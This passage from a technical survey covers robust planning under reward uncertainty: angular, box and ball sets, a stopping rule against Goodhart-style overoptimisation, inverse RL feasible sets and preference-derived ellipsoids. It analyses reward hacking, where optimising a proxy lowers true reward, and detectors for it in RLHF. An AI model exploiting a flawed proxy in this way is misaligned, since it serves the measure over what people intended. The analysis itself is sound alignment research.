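The angular planner switches all at once because its penalty falls at a constant rate until q reaches 1/3. If the first small step towards the second action is worthwhile, so is every later step up to that point. The ball's penalty depends on the total length of x. As the sideways part of x shrinks, reducing it further shortens x by less and less, so the ball planner stops partway.

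The reference policy takes all three actions equally often here, so the norm in ORPO weights them equally. As a result, for correlations between 0.82 and 0.87, ORPO's objective selects the first action alone, while Liu and colleagues' objective selects the mixture.

For a uniform box with half-width w, the penalty is w times the sum of the absolute entries of x. Moving a small probability δ from one action to another, away from the reference policy, changes two entries of x by δ each, which adds 2wδ to the penalty. Moving it from the third action to the first raises the proxy return by 2δ, which exceeds the added penalty when w is below 1. Moving it from the second to the first raises the return by only δ, which exceeds the added penalty when w is below 0.5. The planner therefore chooses only the first action up to a half-width of 0.5, uses the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) from 0.5 to 1, and keeps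 the reference policy above 1.

These are the same policies, in the same order, as for the angular set. The thresholds also match, because the smallest cone around the box has a half-angle of 30° at w = 0.5 and 90° at w = 1.

Under worst-case return, a uniform box does not affect the choice of policy, and the ball leads to mixing only when its radius exceeds 1, instead of 0.82.

### Where the box differs from both other sets

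The box and the angular set give the same policy in the three-action example because there is only one state and D is a plane. They can give different policies when errors in several states matter.

Suppose an agent spends a fifth of its time in each of five states, whatever it does. Each state has two actions, and the better one earns 0.5 more proxy reward in the first state and 0.4 more in each of the others. The reference policy always takes the worse action. One candidate policy switches to the better action in the first state only. Another switches a quarter of the time in each of the other four states. Both candidates move 20% of the total probability from the worse actions to the better ones.

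| Worst-case improvement | Full switch in one state | Partial switch in four states |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only, no uncertainty | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Uniform box, half-width 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Ball, radius 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Angular set, matching angle of 17.4° | 0.047 | 0.061 |

Spreading the change over four states halves the ball's penalty but leaves the box's penalty the same, because only the box allows every entry to be wrong by 0.1 at once. Spreading helps even more with the angular set, because the four-state change is also closer to the proxy's direction.

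### What each set requires

| | Angular set | Box | Euclidean ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must know | A bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | A half-width for each state-action pair, in units of reward | One radius, in units of reward |
| Effect of rescaling the proxy alone | None on the policy | Can change the policy | Can change the policy |
| Coupling between states | All errors share one angle | None | All errors share one radius |
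| Penalty on worst-case improvement | L sin θ · ‖x⊥‖, with the proxy gain multiplied by cos θ | Sum of w(s, a) · \|x(s, a)\| | ε · ‖x‖ |
| Solution method | Second-order cone programme | Linear programme, or Bellman recursion for worst-case return | Second-order cone programme, or policy gradients |

Rescaling the proxy can greatly change the policy chosen with a ball set. With a ball of radius 1, the best policy in the three-action example takes the second action 21% of the time. If the designer doubles the proxy to (2, 0, −2) without adjusting the radius, the matching angle drops from 45° to about 21°, and the planner always takes the first action. If the designer halves the proxy instead, the radius exceeds the proxy's length, and the planner keeps the reference policy. An angular set of 45° gives the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) in all three cases.

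A single number is easier to supply than a half-width for every pair. Gadot and colleagues make this argument for coupled balls, because only one radius has to be learned from data and it can be interpreted as an attacker's budget. The same argument applies to an angle.

Laidlaw and colleagues object to bounds on individual entries because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The same objection applies to an angle that weights every state-action pair equally. If the error is perpendicular to the proxy and ten times as long, the angle is 84°, and almost no change of policy is safe. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the correlation only over pairs that the reference policy visits, so the rewards can differ freely on all other pairs.

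For larger problems, Grand-Clément mentions primal-dual algorithms, which improve the policy and the adversary's reward together. They apply to convex sets over which one can minimise a linear function efficiently. The convex hull of the angular set is such a set, because the formula for the worst reward gives the minimiser directly.

### Four choices that comparisons often mix

The shape of the set is only one of the choices that determine a robust policy. The others are the weighting of state-action pairs in the norm, the baseline, and the criterion. In the three-action example at 33°, changing any one of them changes the result:

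| Change | New setting | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | Angular set, equal weights, uniform reference policy, worst-case improvement | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| Shape | Matching ball | (1, 0, 0) |
| Weighting | Weight 1/2 on the second action and 1/4 on each of the others | (1, 0, 0) |
| Baseline | Reference policy that always takes the second action | (0, 1, 0) |
| Criterion | Minimax regret | (0.94, 0.06, 0) |

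When the second action has a larger weight, an error of the same size in its reward takes up more of the permitted angle. The set therefore allows only smaller errors in that reward, and the planner doesn't switch to the mixture until 35.3°. When the second action is the baseline, the planner keeps it because no move away from it is safe above 30°. Minimax regret gives the second action little weight because it is only slightly better than the first, and only for rewards between 30° and 33° from the proxy on one side.

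The objectives of ORPO and of Liu and colleagues use the same weighting, baseline and criterion, and differ only in the shape of the uncertainty set. In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues also trained the network that estimates visit frequencies for longer than the original ORPO did. To separate the two effects, they ran ORPO with the longer training, and this alone improved its worst-case return. Their own method did better still, but the score was the worst case over rewards with a fixed correlation to the proxy, which is what their method maximises.

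## Stopping optimisation early under an angle bound

A designer with a bound on the angle can also use it in ordinary training to decide when to stop optimising the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results may track what students know until pressure to score well leads some to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on a proxy first raises the true reward and later lowers it.

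### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose training follows steepest ascent, moving from the current occupancy measure in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return also rises if the true reward is less than 90° from the proxy.

Eventually the policy stops taking some action. The corresponding entry of the occupancy measure is then zero, so the path has reached a face of the polytope. From there, steepest ascent follows the projection of the proxy onto that face. The proxy return still rises, but more slowly, and the true return may now fall.

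The three-action example contains one such turn. From the uniform policy, training follows the proxy's direction to (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the third action has no probability left to give. The path then turns by 60° and runs along the edge of the triangle, moving probability from the second action to the first. The two extreme rewards of the angular set at 45° respond differently:

| Policy on the path | Proxy return | True reward (0.299, 0.816, −1.115) | True reward (1.115, −0.816, −0.299) |
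|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.12 |

The two true rewards give identical returns before the turn. After it, the return under one falls and the return under the other more than doubles, and the designer cannot tell from the proxy return which reward applies.

The true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy exceeds the angle between the proxy and the face's normal, the direction perpendicular to the face. In the example, the normal is 30° from the proxy, so the turn cannot lower the true return if the true reward is within 30° of the proxy. A larger angle makes a loss possible but not certain, since the true reward must also point partly against the direction of movement along the face.

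In larger problems the path turns many times, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. If a segment were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier segment. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The path therefore points further away from the proxy as training continues, so the risk to the true reward grows.

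### The stopping rule

The rule applies the earlier pairwise test to each training step. Let π_i be the current policy, π_{i+1} the next one, and L the length of the proxy's projection onto D. Training stops at π_i the first time that

[ J_R̂(π_{i+1}) − J_R̂(π_i) ] / ‖η^{π_{i+1}} − η^{π_i}‖ < L sin θ.

When this inequality holds, the next step would lower the return under at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy. In the three-action example, the rule stops training at (2/3, 1/3, 0) if θ is above 30° and otherwise lets it finish.

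The published pseudocode reverses this inequality, so implementations should use the form given here. As printed, the loop continues only while the ratio is at most L sin θ. From a starting point inside the polytope, where the ratio is L, it would end before the first step. The conference version has the same error.

Karwowski and colleagues also assume that training is concave, meaning that the ratio falls from step to step. Steepest ascent meets this condition, apart from possible ties, and Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to meet it approximately. If the condition fails, the ratio may dip below the threshold and recover, in which case the rule stops training too soon. The rule still protects against losses, because each step taken before the stop passed the test individually. This protection fails if θ is too small, and in the worst case the true reward can then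 fall as far as it would have without the rule.

#### The stopping point need not have the best worst case

The stopping point does not always have the highest worst-case return of all the policies on the path, although Karwowski and colleagues state that it does under concavity. One counterexample has a single state, four actions with proxy rewards (3, 1, −1, −3), a uniform starting policy and θ = 20°. Steepest ascent drops the fourth action, then the third, and then moves from (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) to the first action alone. On that last segment the ratio is 0.32 L, below the threshold of 0.34 L, so the rule stops at (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0). The worst-case improvement over the uniform policy is 1.91 there, but would be 1.98 at the end of the path.

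The last segment lowers the improvement under some rewards in the set. The largest drop is from 2.08 to 2.02. The minimum over the whole set can still rise, because a different reward gives the worst case at the stopping point.

For a maximin planner, the rule can stop optimisation too early but never too late. Up to the stopping point, the return does not fall under any reward in the set, so the worst-case return does not fall either. The policy on the path with the highest worst-case return is therefore at the stopping point or later.

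### How much true reward stopping can lose

Stopping early always gives up proxy return and may give up true return as well. For a proxy and a true reward of length 1 at an angle of θ, Karwowski and colleagues bound the gap between the final policy π_n and the best policy π* for the true reward R:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π_n) ≤ diameter of the polytope − cos θ · ‖η^{π_n} − η^{π_0}‖.

The first term is an upper bound on the true return that could be gained from the starting policy π_0. The second is the gain so far, if training has moved straight in the proxy's direction.

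After the training path turns, the gain can be smaller than the second term, and the bound can fail if training continues without the stopping rule. Suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two states and starts with the action that the proxy rates worse in both. The proxy depends almost entirely on the first state, and the true reward is 30° away from it because switching actions in the second state lowers the true reward. Training to the end switches both actions. The bound then limits the loss to 0.13, but the actual loss is 0.35. The bound holds if the second term is replaced with the worst-case improvement over the angular set, cos θ · x∥ − sin θ · ‖x⊥‖. The two expressions are equal while the path is straight.

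The bound is loose even where it holds. In the three-action example at 45°, with rewards rescaled to length 1, it allows a loss of 1.08 at the stopping point, while the losses under the two true rewards in the table are 0.24 and 0.46.

### Experiments on small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls, and what the rule costs, in environments small enough to solve exactly:

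- grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares with two terminal corners, some of which had a hidden path without penalties
- cliff worlds, in which an agent next to the cliff slips with probability 0.5
- random decision processes with 2 to 512 states
- trees in which half of the leaves end the episode and the others lead back to the root.

For each environment, the experiments used two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, with a random share of the entries set to zero. R₀ was the true reward, and the proxies were the mixtures (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ for ten values of t between 0 and 1. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the mixtures covered a wide range of angles with R₀.

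These tests approximated the path of steepest ascent rather than running it. They solved each problem with an entropy bonus that was gradually weakened, which moves the policy from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy. A second method, which picks actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their optimal value, gave almost the same results.

The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Most of these drops were small, and their sizes were roughly exponentially distributed. In a follow-up on random processes, larger angles were associated with larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). The discount factor mattered much less (0.07), and the number of states had no significant effect.

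With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell. The price was high in some environments, as the researchers' breakdown for the entropy method shows. Losses are percentages of true reward, and a negative loss means that stopping left the agent better off:

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 10% | 0.1% | −43% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% | −49% |
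| Grid worlds | 29% | 21% | −21% |
| Grid worlds with a hidden path | 41% | 36% | −62% |
| Cliff worlds | 44% | 44% | −14% |

In every type of environment, some runs lost essentially everything. Losses were smaller at small angles. Among the runs in which the true reward would have dropped without early stopping, the break-even point on a fitted line is a drop of about 21% of the range of returns. For smaller drops, stopping early lost more on average than the drop it prevented.

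The three-action example suggests why the rule gives up so much return. At 45°, the last segment lowers the return under only a sixth of the arc of possible rewards, yet the rule stops before it. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

### What small problems with a known angle can show

The absence of drops is weak evidence for the rule, because the theorem guarantees there will be none when θ is correct, and the researchers could calculate θ from the true reward. The tests do show that the guarantee held when steepest ascent was only approximated. They are more informative about how much reward is lost by stopping early, which the theory barely limits.

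The 19.3% figure is specific to this way of drawing rewards. People do not create proxies by mixing their goals with random vectors, so real proxies could produce drops more or less often. In the online discussion with Karwowski and colleagues, one critic argued that the important failures concern generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true reward everywhere, optimising it fully loses at most 2ε. Serious failures occur when the proxy is badly wrong in some new situation. The critic's examples were a bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and Soviet factories that made masses of tiny, useless nails because their targets counted nails. The theorem covers such cases only if θ accounts for them, and an estimate of θ based on ordinary snake-catching would not.

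Another critic doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent over occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the rise and fall in language models trained on a learned reward, but this does not establish that the geometric mechanism causes it. Applying the rule at that scale would also require estimates of the change in occupancy at each step, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. The noise would probably trigger the rule early, since random sideways movement lowers the ratio.

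### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later theory gives more reason for care with small angles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: a terminal goal with a large reward M, an instrumental goal useful only for reaching it, and a common state where the agent must spend a long time after each visit to the terminal goal. The last two states have true rewards of 0 and −1, but the proxy gives the instrumental goal M/20. For large M, the two reward vectors are less than 3° apart, yet the best policy for the proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever. The agent can spend only a tiny share of its time at the terminal goal, so the polytope is thin in that direction and a small angle guarantees little.

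Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function can have low training error and still lead to high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises departures from an initial policy. A good fit to the training data therefore does not by itself justify a small θ. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a conclusion like Goodhart's law without using angles: an imperfect proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it causes a catastrophe.

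Early stopping for language models has relied on other signals. *EvalStop* (2026) monitors evaluation scores during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. In a workload where 80% of the jobs used RLHF, stopping a job after two declines in its score reduced wasted computation from 34.5% to 26.9%, with false alarms below 2%. A threshold of four declines stopped almost no jobs. This method doesn't require an angle bound, but it does require an evaluation that tracks the true objective, and it acts only after the score has fallen.

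*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector signals reward hacking. On the language model Llama2-7B, this gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than training to the end on the same reward model, with or without a KL penalty.

The stopping point can also be used to collect more information. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that trains until the next step fails the test, then obtains a better proxy with a smaller angle bound and continues. Every step it takes is safe. They also claim that it ends at the best policy for the true reward, but their proof has a gap. The procedure ends when no step increases the current proxy reward, and if the starting policy already took the best action under the proxy in some state, no step will have tested that choice. Liu and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rewards that their method computes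 to identify which features of the reward most need human feedback.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct the proxy instead of stopping optimisation early. Its tabular tests use proxies that are harsher than random mixtures. Each proxy adds a bonus to three transitions that a poor policy favours. As a result, the best policy for the proxy falls between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return, while a reference policy is at the 40th.

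## Reward sets inferred from demonstrations and preferences

Angular, box and ball sets all start from a proxy reward that someone has already written. Without one, the agent must infer the reward from people's demonstrations or preferences. Each observation rules out some rewards. The uncertainty set consists of those that remain, and its shape depends on the kind of data.

### Rewards that explain a demonstration

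Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, whose policy is π_E. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In terms of occupancy measures, a reward R belongs to this set if

⟨η^{π_E} − η^π, R⟩ ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Only the deterministic policies need to be checked, so the condition is a finite list of linear inequalities. If two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and their positive multiples. The rewards that satisfy the inequalities therefore form a polyhedral cone, a cone with flat sides. Researchers now call this set the feasible set.

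Ng and Russell wrote the conditions for rewards that depend only on the state. If a₁ is the expert's action in each state, and P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a (written P₁ for a₁), the conditions are (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the expert's action must lead to states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action. The zero reward always satisfies these conditions (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

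With one state and two actions, an expert who always takes the first action reveals only that R₁ ≥ R₂. The feasible set is a half-plane that contains (1, 0) and (1000, 0), but also (−1, −5), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If the expert takes each action some of the time, both must be optimal, so R₁ = R₂.

In larger problems the set has an explicit form, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for problems with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version is

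R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and A is non-negative and equals zero for the actions the expert takes. The terms in V are potential shaping with potential −V. Apart from shaping, then, a feasible reward is just a list of penalties for actions that the expert never takes. A deterministic expert leaves |S|(|A| − 1) such pairs, which is also the dimension of D, so the cone in D has exactly as many edges as D has dimensions.

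In the three-action example, if the expert always takes the first action, the feasible cone has edges (1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1). These are 120 degrees apart, and D is a plane, so the cone is exactly the set of directions in D within 60 degrees of (2, −1, −1), which is an angular constraint. In higher dimensions the feasible cone has flat faces, so a round cone can only approximate it.

### Why the rewards need a bound

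In the original environment, copying the expert has zero regret under every feasible reward, so robust planning cannot improve on it. Uncertainty about the reward matters when the agent has to act under new dynamics or constraints. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study this case in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* and show that the worst-case regret is infinite unless one restricts the feasible set to a bounded part.

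The same difficulty arises when looking for a single reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. But multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the separation by ten, so the linear programme needs an upper limit on the reward (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

Metelli and colleagues keep every entry between −1 and 1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead require non-negative entries that add up to 1. The choice can affect behaviour. Suppose an expert chose item 1 when items 2 and 3 were also available, and a robot must now choose between item 2 and a gamble that yields item 1 with probability 3/4 and item 3 otherwise. The advantage of the gamble is (3/4)R₁ + (1/4)R₃ − R₂, and the robot minimises its largest regret:

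| Restriction on the feasible rewards | Range of the gamble's advantage | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Entries between −1 and 1 | −0.50 to 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Non-negative entries with sum 1 | −0.13 to 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Length 1 in D | −0.31 to 1.27 | 0.81 |

The three restrictions allow the same rankings of the items. They differ in how large the rewards can be in each direction, and the demonstration gives no information about that size.

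A linear programme gives the worst case of any change in behaviour. Let each row of a matrix B be a change in occupancy that the data show to be harmless, so that the feasible rewards satisfy BR ≥ 0. If the entries of R lie between −1 and 1, duality gives

min_R ⟨x, R⟩ = − min_{λ ≥ 0} ‖x − Bᵀλ‖₁.

The worst-case improvement is thus the negative of the distance from x to the nearest combination of changes known to be harmless. For a switch from item 2 to the gamble, it is −0.5. It can never be positive, because the zero reward is feasible, so every change that the data certify as harmless has a worst-case improvement of 0. The same is true when the reward set is a cone around a proxy.

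Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias a particular bound introduces, and that the minimax-regret problem is hard to solve. They instead plan for the average reward over a bounded part of the feasible set. They choose this part so that its volume is the same for every deterministic expert policy, which a cube of rewards does not always ensure. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In the example, the average reward is (1, 0, 0), and the robot always takes the gamble. In their grid-world simulations, the agent repeated the expert's actions wherever it could, even though those actions now moved it in the opposite direction.

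### Estimating the feasible set

In practice the agent must estimate both the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. *Offline Inverse RL* traces work on this problem from Ng and Russell's implicit definition of the feasible set to an explicit one in 2021, followed by algorithms with guarantees. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the largest distance from a reward in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest reward in the other. For problems with H steps, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of

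H³ |S| |A| (|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples to bring this error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Sampling all state-action pairs equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

Extra assumptions about the reward can make the estimated reward set unstable. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and two actions each lead to either s₊ or s₋. If the expert chooses the action that leads to s₊ slightly more often, s₊ must be at least as good as s₋. But if a tiny estimation error makes that action appear less likely to lead to s₊, the estimate implies that s₋ is at least as good as s₊. Metelli and colleagues show that the distance between the true and estimated reward sets is then at least 1, however small the error.

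Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is very large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They propose scoring each reward by the expert's regret under it. With linear features, the amount of data needed for this depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

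This score depends on the scale of the reward, unlike membership of the cone. In the two-action case, an expert who takes the first action has a regret of 1 under the reward (1, 2) but only 0.001 under (0.001, 0.002), although both rewards favour the second action. A common way to allow for imperfect experts is to assume that the expert's regret is at most ε. The resulting set also depends on scale, because it contains every sufficiently small reward, whatever its direction.

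Kim and colleagues use bounds on each expert's regret to combine several experts, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each expert contributes a set of rewards, and the agent keeps the intersection of these sets. A new expert is sure to shrink the intersection if the bound on that expert's regret is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs already visited and α is the share of time the new expert spends outside them. With ten visited pairs and a share of 20%, the bound must be below 0.02.

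They also prove that the regret of the truly optimal policy under any remaining reward is at most ‖η − η*‖₁ + ε. Here η* is the optimal occupancy measure, and η and ε are the occupancy measure and regret bound of any expert or any average of experts. Two common methods that fit a single reward can stay wrong by a fixed amount even when this bound is close to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that estimating the feasible set takes more data with one optimal expert and several weaker ones than with the optimal expert alone.

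Kim and colleagues note that requiring a reward's entries to add up to 1 still leaves the constant reward in the set. This reward is uninformative because all policies are equally good under it. Its length in D is zero, so no angular set contains it.

### Weights on known features

In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well under an unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The return of a policy π is then ⟨w, μ(π)⟩, where w is the unknown weight vector and μ(π) lists the discounted averages of the features under π. The uncertainty set therefore contains weight vectors, which usually have far fewer dimensions than reward vectors.

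Abbeel and Ng let w be any vector of length at most 1. The worst-case improvement over the expert is then

min_{‖w‖ ≤ 1} ⟨w, μ(π) − μ(π_E)⟩ = −‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖,

so the maximin policy matches the expert's feature averages. Syed and Schapire (2008), in *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning*, work in the same framework but take the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. An adversary with this set puts all the weight on the feature where the agent compares worst with the expert:

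min_w ⟨w, μ(π) − μ(π_E)⟩ = min_i [ μ_i(π) − μ_i(π_E) ].

For example, suppose the expert's feature averages are (0.50, 0.60) and another policy's are (0.70, 0.65). With the ball, the other policy's worst-case improvement is −0.21, because the weights might be negative. With the simplex, it is 0.05, because the policy is better on both features. Copying the expert gives a worst-case improvement of 0 with either set, and only with the simplex can another policy do better.

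Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary who picks the weights. In each round, the agent plans for the current weights, and the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the agent did worst relative to the expert. After enough rounds, a policy chosen at random from all the rounds is nearly a maximin policy. With enough demonstrations, it is at worst slightly worse than the expert and may be substantially better. Without an expert, the same algorithm maximises the lowest feature average.

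The simplex requires knowing which features are desirable, which a designer may well know. The ball requires only that the features suffice to express the reward. Multiplying all the weights in either set by the same positive number leaves the maximin policy unchanged, but changing the units of one feature can alter it. Non-negative weight vectors lie within 45 degrees of the equal-weight vector when there are two features and within 72 degrees when there are ten, so knowing only the signs of the weights leaves a wide range of possible directions.

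### Comparisons without noise

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to demonstrate good behaviour. If a person prefers trajectory ω₂ to ω₁ and never makes mistakes, the true reward must give ω₂ a return at least as high as that of ω₁. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists this constraint alongside those from demonstrations. Each comparison defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, and several together define a polyhedral cone. The constraints are invariant to scale, and the worst-case formula with the matrix B applies again, with one row per comparison.

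In the three-action example, suppose a person ranks the first action above the second and the second above the third. The reward directions consistent with this ranking run from (2, −1, −1) to (1, 1, −2), which are 60 degrees apart. The centre of this range is (1, 0, −1), the proxy in the example, so a reliable ranking justifies an angular set of exactly 30 degrees around that proxy. With four actions, the smallest round cone that contains all rewards consistent with a full ranking has a half-angle of about 36 degrees.

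A few comparisons may not be enough to determine which of two policies is better. In a simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, a learner used one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much higher the return of one driving policy was than that of another. Rewards were between 0 and 1, and the true difference in return was 0.39. The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so even the sign was uncertain. The midpoint, 0.20, had the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64.

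### Noisy comparisons and ellipsoids

The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices. It sets the probability that a person chooses the first of two options to 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the first option's reward minus the second's. This gives rewards a unit, since a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the better option. Noisy choices can therefore reveal the scale of the reward only if the model describes the noise correctly, while perfectly consistent choices cannot reveal it at all.

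With finite data, the maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ comes with an ellipsoid of plausible rewards. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, derive one for each state. If N_ij is the number of comparisons between actions i and j, and v = r − r̂ is the error, then with high probability

Σ_{i<j} N_ij (v_i − v_j)² ≤ ρ.

The bound ρ grows with the number of actions and the required confidence. The left-hand side equals vᵀLv for a matrix L, the Laplacian of the graph in which comparisons connect the actions. The set is a ball in a norm that the data determine, and the worst-case improvement of a change x in action probabilities is

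⟨x, r̂⟩ − √ρ · √(xᵀL⁺x),

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L. The penalty is small for a switch between actions that people have compared often. As with any ball, rescaling the estimate alone can alter the policy.

Ahmed and colleagues replace this ellipsoid with a box. They fix the average reward at zero and give each action its own interval, with half-width κ(a) = √ρ · √(L⁺_aa), so the worst case subtracts κ(a) from each estimated reward. Their method builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the robust policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(a)/β) and then renormalised, so the model does not need to be retrained.

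This simplification discards information about how errors in the rewards are correlated. Suppose people have compared actions 1 and 2 a hundred times, but actions 2 and 3 only four times. In units of √ρ, the ellipsoid allows an error of up to 0.10 in the difference between the rewards for actions 1 and 2. The box has half-widths of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.34 for the three actions, so it allows an error of up to 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.35 in that difference.

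The box also depends on the choice of zero point for the rewards. Setting the first action's reward to 0, instead of setting the average reward to 0, changes the half-widths to 0, 0.10 and 0.51, which penalises the third action much more heavily relative to the first. Using the full ellipsoid to measure improvement over a reference policy avoids this dependence.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with safe and risky actions, uneven numbers of comparisons and twice the original randomness. The method achieved a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for ordinary DPO, and had 73% fewer constraint violations than ordinary DPO. The evidence from language models is weaker. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reweighting left the accuracy of predicted preferences at 58%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%, but widened the gap in log-probability between preferred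 and rejected answers from 21.97 to 23.05.

### Probability distributions over rewards

A hard boundary treats a barely plausible reward like a very likely one. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a probability distribution instead. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the environment they have in mind. The probability of a proxy R̂ given a true reward R is proportional to

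exp(β · the true return, in the design environment, of the behaviour that R̂ produces).

Bayes' rule gives a distribution over true rewards. In the lava example, the distribution of lava's reward stays as wide as the prior. An angular set can't single out lava's reward as more uncertain, because it allows equally large errors in all directions perpendicular to the proxy. The likelihood depends on the product of β and the reward, so the prior has to determine the reward's scale.

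To plan cautiously, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample rewards from this distribution and maximise the return under the worst one. The set's size depends on the number of draws, since a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme reward.

BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), which Brown, Niekum and Petrik introduced in 2020, has a more stable objective. It maximises

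λ · E[⟨η, R⟩] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[⟨η, R⟩],

where the conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution. Take 20 equally likely rewards and a safe action that always earns 1. A risky action earns 3 under 18 of the rewards and −10 under the other two. The risky action has a mean of 1.7, but its CVaR at α = 90% is −10, so BROIL chooses it only if λ exceeds 0.94. At α = 80% the CVaR is −3.5, and a λ above 0.87 is enough.

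This objective also corresponds to an uncertainty set. With N sampled rewards, the CVaR is the worst return over all weighted averages of the samples in which no weight exceeds 1/((1 − α)N). At α = 0, the only such average is the mean reward. When α is so high that the tail contains a single sample, the set is the convex hull of the samples, and the problem becomes ordinary maximin planning. The parameter λ then shrinks the set towards the mean. For a finite sample, the problem is a linear programme over occupancy measures. The set is based on the demonstrations and a prior. The result depends on the scale of each sampled reward, because multiplying one of them by ten can put it in the tail.

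### Minimax regret over a polytope

Maximin planning is easy when the reward set is a polytope, but minimising the maximum regret is hard. For a fixed policy, regret is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so it is convex and reaches its highest value at a corner of the polytope. If there are few corners, one can compute the best return at each and then find the policy by solving a linear programme. But a box for 10 states and 2 actions has 2²⁰ corners, about a million. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard in general.

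Regan and Boutilier reduce the uncertainty by asking the user questions, such as whether the reward for a particular state-action pair is at least b. Each answer cuts off part of the polytope. The most useful questions concern pairs with wide intervals that the current solution visits often, so the user never has to specify most rewards precisely. The questioning can stop once the maximum regret is acceptable. The answers are direct evidence about the reward, but they depend on a scale for which the user needs fixed points, such as the best and worst possible outcomes.

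### Regret as an angle

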